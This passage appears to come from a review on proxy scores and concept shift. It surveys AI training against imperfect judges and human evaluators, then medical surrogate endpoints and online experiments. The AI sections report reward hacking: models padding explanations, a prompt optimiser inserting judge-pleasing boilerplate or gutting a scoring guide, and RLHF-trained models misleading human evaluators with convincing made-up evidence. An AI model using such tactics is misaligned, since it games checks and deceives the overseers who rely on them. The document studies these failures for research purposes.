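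These results include a clear case of beneficial concept shift. Hou reversed the checker's verdicts at random, so its error rates should be the same for any policy. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer is right if it passes the checker with a 10% error rate. This chance is 67% before training, when 18.3% of all answers are right, and 88% after training, when about 44% are right.

These results don't show that training gave better answers than selection. The percentages of gain kept are relative to different maximums, and Hou warns against comparing the accuracy figures directly because the two halves used different questions. Only one training run used the accurate checker, so the exact percentages for training are uncertain.

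Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous in training because the model can learn the pattern. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker accepted wrong answers that fell within an interval around the right one. Training raised the pass rate of wrong answers to nearly 100%. Halving the interval to cover only one side of the right answer reduced false passes at the start, but the trained models ended up worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

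Selection and training can also be combined by training a model on those of its own programs that pass a checker. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), replacing a quarter of the correct programs with incorrect ones that had passed the checker lowered performance by 2.57 percentage points. Replacing them with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable drop. Wrongly rejecting a correct program does little harm when the checker is a filter, because other correct programs can take its place, but when the checker supplies the reward, the same mistake penalises the model for writing a correct program.

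### Prompt revision

An optimiser can also raise a score by rewriting a model's instructions. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats this as a third method, alongside changing the model's weights and selecting among its outputs. A revised prompt can alter every later answer, as training does. The prompt is easy to read, but its effects may be hard to predict.

Wahi compares the methods in a calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. Score A overrates two bad outputs that are rare under the base policy. Score B overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the base policy produces. Wahi models training as an ideal reweighting of the outputs and prompt revision as a more restricted reweighting. The table shows the average true reward, which is 0.31 under the base policy. Wahi gives most of these figures, and the rest follow from the stated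 probabilities and rewards.

| Method | Score A, best result along the way | Score A, strongest optimisation | Score B, strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt revision | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under score A, the restricted method can't concentrate on the rare bad outputs, so it avoids the worst of the decline. The restriction gives no protection under score B, because the overrated output is already common. With best-of-n, just two draws lower the true reward under score B from 0.31 to 0.18.

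The calculation can only show covariate shift, because no two outputs have the same score. Concept shift would require outputs of different quality to share a score, so that a new prompt could change their proportions at that score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar effect in real prompt revision. In the systems it covers, which review contracts and legal documents, one language model (the optimiser) repeatedly edits another's prompt to improve its evaluation results. One judge, which checked whether the system's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers, gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

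We can take that precision as the goal. If passes had met it at rate a and fails at rate b both before and after the edit, the overall rate would have risen by 0.569 × (a − b), since the pass rate rose by 56.9 percentage points. With the 80% and 10% from the 1,000-outcome example, that would be a gain of about 40 points. The overall rate did not rise, so either passes had never met the goal more often than fails or the edit changed what a pass meant. Wahi's account supports the second explanation, since the edit made explanations pass without improving them.

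This is evidence from a single case, and precision at finding defects isn't the same as the quality of the explanations. The number of cases was probably small too, since the legal compliance suites listed had fewer than 20 each. In a suite that small, a pass rate of 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%. Unless the figures pool several suites, the two pass rates must cover different numbers of cases.

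In another case, the optimiser edited the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing ratings in the required format, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. Human ratings tended to be near the middle, so the average error compared with them fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. The error had previously reflected how well the judge could rate code, but for this prompt it reflected only how close human ratings were to 3.

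Testing a revised prompt on new cases may not detect such problems. In Wahi's largest suite, pass rates rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on held-out cases. This suggests the optimiser hadn't just memorised cases. But an edit that exploits the judge's preference for certain words would also raise the pass rate on new cases if the same judge marks them.

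### Comparing the goal rate at matched scores

A decisive experiment would optimise one frozen score by best-of-n, by training and by prompt revision, each at several strengths, starting from the same base model and set of prompts. Researchers would then sort every policy's outputs into narrow score bands and measure how often the outputs in each band meet the goal. Any difference from the base policy's rate in the same band would be concept shift. Researchers would have to compare the rates separately for each prompt, or give each prompt the same weight for every policy, because pooling the prompts can create an apparent shift.

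*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) comes close to such an experiment, but it compares judges rather than optimisers. It trains a model to write code using verdicts from either a smaller or a larger language model, then measures each judge's precision on the outputs of the model trained on its verdicts. Precision here is the share of passing programs that really work, P(G|pass). The smaller judge had lower precision, but there was only one run per judge, and the difference could come from the judges or from how often each trained model wrote correct programs.

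Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend that researchers report a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Since selection by score also changes error rates, researchers would also need the policy's overall success rate to calculate P(G|pass).

The number of outputs to check would be manageable at ordinary scores. Distinguishing a goal rate of 80% from one of 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 290 independent outputs per policy in each score band. Best-of-n would be a control, because its goal rates should match the base policy's at every score and a mismatch would indicate a mistake in the experiment. It would also supply base-policy outputs at high scores, which random sampling would rarely find. If the trained model reaches scores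 that even best-of-60,000 doesn't, the researchers will have no base-policy goal rate to compare with at those scores.

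## Training runs that checked the judge against the truth

Several groups have trained a model on a judge's score and separately measured whether the model's outputs met the goal. These runs can show whether a pass from the judge still means what it did before training. If the meaning has changed, they can sometimes also show whether the change came from the judge's error rates, the policy's overall success rate (the base rate) or, in pooled data, the mix of problems.

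### A weak judge and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In rubric-based training, each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is their weighted share of the total. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

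| Field and judge | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medical, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

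The two error columns show errors as a share of all criteria. For the last column, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model with its version from 25 training steps earlier. They took the criteria that the judge credited only in the later version and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

The rise in that column could occur even if the weak judge's accuracy didn't change. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a random 10% of unmet criteria each time it grades. Early in training, most new credits are for criteria the model has learned to meet. Once the model stops learning, many new credits are random errors, so a larger share of them is wrong even though the judge's error rate is the same.

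The scores are better evidence. The weak judge's average score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. With fixed error rates, a judge's average score can rise only if the answers meet more criteria, so the weak judge's error rates on this model's answers must have changed. A change in the mix of questions can't be the reason, because Mahmoud and colleagues used the same 300 test questions in each field throughout. The strong judge's average score stayed close to the panel's, which suggests that its error rates changed little.

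The weak judge made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs. In 36% of them the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. The judge was a fixed model, so training probably produced more answers of the kinds it misjudged, which is a change in the within-score mix.

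Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of new credits that the panel rejected again rose by about 25 percentage points.

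They found a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much the model's probability of giving those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to answer as if the rubric were always in its instructions. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

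The panel is a stronger judge, but its verdicts are still only a proxy for the truth. Its members agree with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they might miss some of the same errors as the judges used in training. Each combination of judge and field also had only one run.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge's score remained a good guide to whether an answer met the rubric, but not to whether the answer was better. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

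Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are lopsided. About 90% of their weight goes to things an answer should contain and under 9% to faults it should avoid. Training raised the share of desired content that answers included from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of faults they avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew much longer and contained more false claims.

So the same score can stay valid for one goal and fail for another. The failure might be concept shift, where the model learns to earn credit by adding material that makes an answer worse. But perhaps high rubric scores never went with better answers overall, even for the original model, and training only made high scores more common without changing how they relate to quality. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the quality of the original model's high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

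### Judges with one known defect

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task in which a program can compute the true score, so they needed no panel. A model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of necessary features that the explanation cites, and deducts points for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

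They trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps, using either this exact score or one with a deliberate defect. On 96 held-out cases, the true score was 0.731 before training. The table also shows how often, before training, each judge ranked the worse of two sample explanations higher, counting ties as half.

| What the judge does | Pairs misranked before training | True score after training |
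|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |

The judges in the second and third rows do not penalise explanations for citing irrelevant features. If three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites exactly those three has a true score of 1. One that adds five irrelevant features has a true score of about 0.55, but both judges still give it full marks. When trained with the judge that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations to about eight features each, and the judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell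 to 0.667. With the other judge, the scores were 0.974 and 0.692.

This looks like concept shift caused by a change in the mix of explanations that receive the same score. The trained models cited more features than the original model normally did, so a high score increasingly indicated a padded explanation.

The judge that checked only the decision misranked half of the pairs, yet the true score hardly changed. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps the explanations all received the same score and the model had nothing to learn from. Random errors in detecting which features an explanation cited slowed learning but didn't teach the model to pad its explanations. A language model used as the judge did about as well as the exact program.

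Arunkumar and colleagues also class the judge that merges related features as harmless, which is a little generous. That judge matched the exact judge with one random seed (0.844 against 0.838) but fell short with the other (0.806 against 0.905), although both runs ended well above the starting score.

A judge's overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the damage. It mattered more whether the judge overrated something the model could easily do more of, much as Gupta and Joshi concluded from their review. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the judge that checks whether the cited features settle the decision always led to a lower true score than the exact judge, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The amount of damage varied, and five attempts to explain the variation failed.

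Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested a much cruder score, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. They used it to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The score favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so the model kept writing until it was cut off, before the final line where the answer belonged.

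Even a collapse this severe may be largely covariate shift. A long response from the original model would also have lost its last line at the limit, so a high score earned through length may already have been a bad sign. We can learn little about the model's legal ability from the few answers that remained. Their accuracy was 65.7%, up from 55.6%, but there were only about 35 of them. In a smaller test, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one right answer out of five.

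### A judge whose probabilities held up

Training on an imperfect judge doesn't have to make its score misleading. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right without seeing the reference answer. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI, so an independent test would be valuable.

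The judge's probability comes from a specially trained output layer instead of a written verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. They then adjust the probabilities with a two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and keep the formula fixed during training.

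Each training run produced 25,600 answers (eight answers to each of 32 problems at each of 100 steps). Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all of them against the reference answers. They grouped the answers by the judge's probability that each was right, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share that were right in each group. This calibration error was 0.074, or about seven percentage points on average. The error was 0.141 for a judge that had the same underlying model, prompt and adjustments but used the model's ordinary output probabilities.

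A judge that gave every answer the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report the mean squared error of the probabilities as well as the calibration error. The mean squared error was 0.077 for their judge and 0.106 for the other judge. Their judge was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones at every level of difficulty, and the gap between its score and the truth stayed stable during training.

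The trained model's accuracy on the MATH500 test also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a model trained with the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the judge's scores and not from the training procedure alone. The contribution of the better calibration is less clear. Agnihotri and Kapoor had predicted that their judge would produce a more accurate model than a less calibrated judge would, but they describe the evidence for this as partial.

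These results suggest that the judge's error rates stayed roughly steady while the base rate rose a little, from 72.2% to 76.8%. That rise wouldn't disturb calibration much. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.27, so if the error rates stayed exactly the same, answers that had been right 80% of the time at a given score would now be right about 84% of the time.

The run was also short. In the medical training with the weak judge, the HealthBench score didn't peak until step 200, so a test that stopped at step 100 would have missed the decline. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the models and settings differed. We don't know whether the calibrated judge would hold up under much longer training.

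The judge became overconfident on hard problems. In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The model still gained 1.9 points on MATH500, reaching 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key.

The main cause may be the mix of problems rather than a new way of fooling the judge. Choosing problems that the model usually fails lowers the base rate of correct answers. Unless the judge can tell from the text exactly how hard each problem is, it will overestimate how likely the answers to these problems are to be correct, even if its probabilities are accurate on average across the full set of problems. The low average of 0.28 suggests that the judge detected much of the difficulty, but not all.

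### Human judges

People's judgements can lose their meaning too. In an earlier experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks and then asked people to evaluate the results (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One task was to answer two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the chosen answer, and the other was to write programs.

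For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study tended to rely on a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question answering and 10 students with experience in programming. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they weren't told which model had produced it. They could read the passage and run the programs on their own test cases. An approval here means the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was right.

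| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The rise in the last column can't come from a different mix of problems, because that column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

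We can use these figures to work out how much an approval meant. Let a be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, c the share that are correct, and e the share that they misjudge. Adding a and c counts each correct, approved output twice. It also counts each wrong approval and each wrong rejection once, and subtracting e removes these. So a + c − e is twice the share of outputs that are both correct and approved, and

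P(correct|approved) = (a + c − e)/(2a)

For questions with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8 and the error rate rose by 7.4. The share of answers that were both correct and approved therefore rose by only (9.4 − 1.8 − 7.4)/2, or 0.1 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

Calculating P(correct|approved) also requires the starting levels of correctness and approval. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication attempt by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, reports that correctness on the questions started at about 52%. The estimate here assumes that evaluators approved 50–70% of answers before training, and the exact value has little effect on the result. Under that assumption, an approved answer had a 58–61% chance of being correct before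 training and a 51–52% chance afterwards, which is barely better than guessing between the two options. The small drop in correctness would account for only about two points of this fall, so most of it comes from the change in the evaluators' error rates.

The drop was larger for programs. About 35% were correct before training, and Wen and colleagues report that this share barely rose. If it stayed at 35%, and evaluators approved between 35% and 50% of programs before training, the chance that an approved program was correct fell from about 54% to about 40%.

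Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models' wrong outputs won approval. The original model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while some of the trained model's wrong ones passed all of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On the questions, both models made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent.

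As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, given for choosing the right answer or passing every test. On 160 of the problems, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The base rate of correct outputs moved more than the evaluators' willingness to approve, and an approval may have become a better sign of a correct output. On the questions, the true reward gave the models no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

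### A replication with a stronger model

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models didn't see the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model trained this way had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

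They then repeated the question task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. This time the model and the general reward model both saw the full passages, and the model could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the model's passages and hid the passage from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The lack of information therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

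Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They accept that it is debatable whether the resulting deception counts as unintended.

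The critique affects how far we can generalise from the experiment more than what it measured. A reward model that can't see the passage has little information about which answer is right, so its score may have been a poor indicator of correctness even before optimisation. The human evaluators did have the passage, and they still became worse at judging the answers. Under that policy, their approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right, although a properly trained model might not have behaved in the same way.

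The replication had no human evaluators, so it can't show how often approved answers from the improved model would have been correct. Wen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that evaluators approved about 65% of the original model's correct answers and 47% of its wrong ones. If those rates had applied throughout the replication, an approved answer would have been right 57% of the time before training and 78% afterwards, purely because a larger share of the model's answers were correct. The gain would have been smaller if the wrong answers had become more persuasive.

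The programming result has held up better so far. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment with the faults fixed, but they would be somewhat surprised if the faults accounted for most of the effect.

Other work found that people's immediate reactions can be a poor guide to how well a model has served them. In *RLHS* (2025), people used chatbots while deciding what to buy, and their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate human feedback dropped sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that similar training raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified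 claims all became more common in its shopping scenarios. Neither result establishes concept shift, because neither includes a comparison of equally rated responses.

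## Medical trials and online experiments that measured both proxy and goal

Many of the experiments so far used a stand-in for the goal, such as a larger reward model, or took place in a simulator. Medical trials and online experiments can measure goals that people care about, such as survival or whether customers keep coming back. They also compare a new policy, such as a new drug or a change to a website, with the base policy, which the control group receives. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the treatment. If they record both the proxy and the goal, they can check whether P(G|M) is the same in both groups.

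### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. Tumour size, for example, can stand in for survival in a cancer trial, and doctors can measure it years earlier. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using one. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received:

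P(G|M=m, treated) = P(G|M=m, control) for every m

If P_new is the distribution in the treated group and P_0 the distribution in the control group, this condition means there is no concept shift. (Prentice's own version concerns the rate of events such as deaths at each point in time, given the surrogate's history up to then.) A treatment that meets the condition can affect the outcome only by changing how common each surrogate value is, so if it doesn't change the surrogate's distribution, it doesn't change the outcome's either. For a change in the surrogate to imply a change in the outcome, the surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the effects at different surrogate values must not cancel out.

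Prentice illustrates how demanding this is with breast cancer screening. Suppose researchers judge a screening programme by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. Screening can change how many women have an advanced cancer, but it must not change the risk of death among women who have one or among women who don't. If the definition of "advanced" is too narrow, it leaves out cancers that kill, and screening may affect those deaths without changing the number of advanced cancers. If the definition is too broad, it covers cancers of very different severity, and screening may shift the mix towards milder ones.

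Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about how many surrogates would qualify, and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but the groups didn't show the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. One possible reason is that people who have just lowered their blood pressure keep some of the risk from the years when it was high. The same reading would then mean a higher risk for them than for people whose blood pressure was never high.

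Checking the criterion requires a trial that measures the final outcome, which surrogates are meant to make unnecessary. A trial may also find no difference between the groups because it has too few patients. A guideline on trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

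### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The simplest cause is a harmful effect of the treatment that does not act through the surrogate.

| Group | Patients with a good surrogate value | Survival if good | Survival if poor | Overall survival |
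|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Treated, as forecast | 90% | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Treated, with a toxic side effect | 90% | 78% | 58% | 76% |

The drug raises survival by 8 points by improving the surrogate, but its side effect lowers survival by 12. Among treated patients, survival is still 20 points higher for those with a good surrogate value than for those with a poor one, so researchers can't detect the drug's net harm from the correlation within the treated group.

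If the harm from a side effect is constant, the surrogate is still somewhat useful, because a drug that improves it more will still save more lives. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a worse case, in which the risk of lethal toxicity rises in proportion to the benefit, so improving the surrogate may not improve survival at all.

The paradox can also occur when a drug works only through the surrogate. Suppose the drug raises the surrogate by one point in 80% of patients, who live one month longer for each point gained. It lowers the surrogate by one point in the other 20%, who live ten months less for each point lost. The average surrogate value rises by 0.6 points, but average survival falls by 1.2 months. The drug has changed the mix of patients at each surrogate value. If the surrogate only shares a cause with the outcome, like the barometer in Ashton's simulation, improving it may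 do nothing for the patient.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: higher surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, and treated patients do at least as well as control patients with the same value. Under these conditions, giving the control group the treated group's surrogate values could only improve its outcomes. The treated group would still do at least as well, because the remaining comparison is between patients with equal values. These conditions are looser than Prentice's because they permit beneficial concept shift.

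### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, is a real case of the paradox. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that US regulators approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a serious rhythm disorder. CAST was a response to safety data that had linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease.

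The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats subsided when they tried the drugs. They then gave flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

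We can use these totals to estimate the size of the concept shift. We assume that fewer extra beats never meant a higher risk in the placebo group. The old relationship would then forecast a death rate of at most 3.5% for the drug group, which had fewer extra beats. The actual rate was 4.8 points higher, give or take about 2.4 points for chance. So, for at least some counts of extra beats, patients on the drugs must have died more often than patients on placebo with the same count.

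The mechanism was unclear, but non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have made rhythm problems deadlier without making them more frequent. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests. A simulation built on the old relationship would have forecast fewer deaths, because nobody would have known to include the harmful effect.

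### A surrogate with a better record

Kidney failure can take many years to develop, so researchers often measure how quickly a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR) declines. GFR is how fast the kidneys filter the blood. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) describes a meta-analysis by Inker and colleagues that compared each treatment's effect on the decline in GFR with its effect on kidney failure. The meta-analysis covered 186,312 participants in 66 randomised trials of 17 interventions.

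*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reports that treatments' effects on GFR decline over three years accounted for 97% of the variation between trials in their clinical effects (95% interval 82% to 100%). Slowing the decline by 0.75 ml/min per 1.73 m² a year was associated with a 23% lower hazard of the clinical endpoint. A treatment with no effect on the decline would probably have little clinical effect (a hazard ratio between 0.91 and 1.01), so there was little sign of benefits or harms that did not act through GFR.

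This is a relationship across treatments, whereas Prentice's criterion is about patients within a trial. Here M is a treatment's effect on the surrogate and G is its effect on the outcome. The relationship across treatments may be more useful for assessing a new drug, provided the drug resembles those in the earlier trials.

The surrogate and the clinical endpoint agree partly because of how they are defined. The endpoint usually combined dialysis or a transplant with a doubling of creatinine in the blood or a GFR below 15, and laboratories commonly estimate GFR from creatinine. The surrogate is also weakened because many treatments change GFR as soon as a patient starts taking them, and this first change differs from the long-term trend. *Surrogate endpoints in diabetic kidney disease* reports that a 2018 workshop of regulators and kidney specialists judged the rate of GFR decline reliable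 for early-stage disease only if treatments had no such immediate effect.

A drug can improve both a surrogate and the clinical outcome even if it changes how the two are related. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, which US regulators approved for type 2 diabetes because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. The drug may have protected the heart in some way unrelated to glucose. If so, patients who take it have a lower risk of cardiovascular death than patients with the same glucose level who don't.

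### Estimating long-term effects with a surrogate index

Often no past trial of a similar treatment has measured the long-term outcome. For such cases, *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their short-term outcomes. The other contains historical records of short-term and long-term outcomes, but no information about the treatment.

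The researcher uses the historical records to predict the long-term outcome from short-term results and background characteristics. This prediction is called the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

Besides random assignment or an adequate substitute for it, the method needs two assumptions:

- Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion. Within the experiment, people with the same short-term results and background have the same expected outcome whether or not they received the treatment.
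- Comparability means that people with the same short-term results and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the historical records as in the experiment.

Together, these two assumptions mean that the historical P(G|M) applies to both groups in the experiment. Researchers can't test either assumption with the two datasets, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

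Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how the method can fail. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who are not interested in the product, so an index based on clicks will overestimate the sales it produces. Adding the time people spend on the website as another surrogate should reduce the error.

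They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. They withheld the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and the records of who had received training at three other sites. An index based on the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the programme's measured nine-year effect on employment in Riverside, with a standard error 35% smaller. The estimate is more precise because it ignores later variation unrelated to the surrogates. This was a favourable test of comparability, since the historical records came from other sites of the same programme.

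### Two hundred tests at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the method on 200 A/B tests (randomised experiments that compare versions of a product) of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The tests included 1,098 arms, or groups of users assigned to a particular version. They built an index from the first 14 days of an outcome metric and compared its results (positive, negative or not statistically significant) with the effects measured over 63 days.

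The verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but high agreement was likely because most effects weren't significant. Always answering "not significant", whatever the data, would have matched about 79% of the 63-day verdicts. The published percentages also conflict slightly. About 86.5% of the index's verdicts were "not significant", 7.5 points more than for the 63-day measurement, so the two can't have agreed in more than 92.5% of cases.

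The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches every change with a significant positive effect. For every 100 changes that it would launch using the 63-day results, it would launch 65 using the index, plus about 17 others whose 63-day effect wasn't significantly positive. None of the changes that it would have launched using the index had a significantly negative effect over 63 days.

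Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing is probably worth the missed launches. Netflix would need to run only about 53% more experiments to achieve the same gains, assuming the extra experiments were just as promising, and two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many.

The proxy and the goal are unusually close in this case. The 63-day outcome is a daily average that includes the first 14 days, so 22% of the days count towards both. Random fluctuations in those days move both measurements in the same direction, which raises agreement even if the treatment has no effect.

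### New kinds of treatment and stronger optimisation

Other companies also report that short-term and long-term effects usually agree in direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that reversals were rare, although systematic public evidence is scarce.

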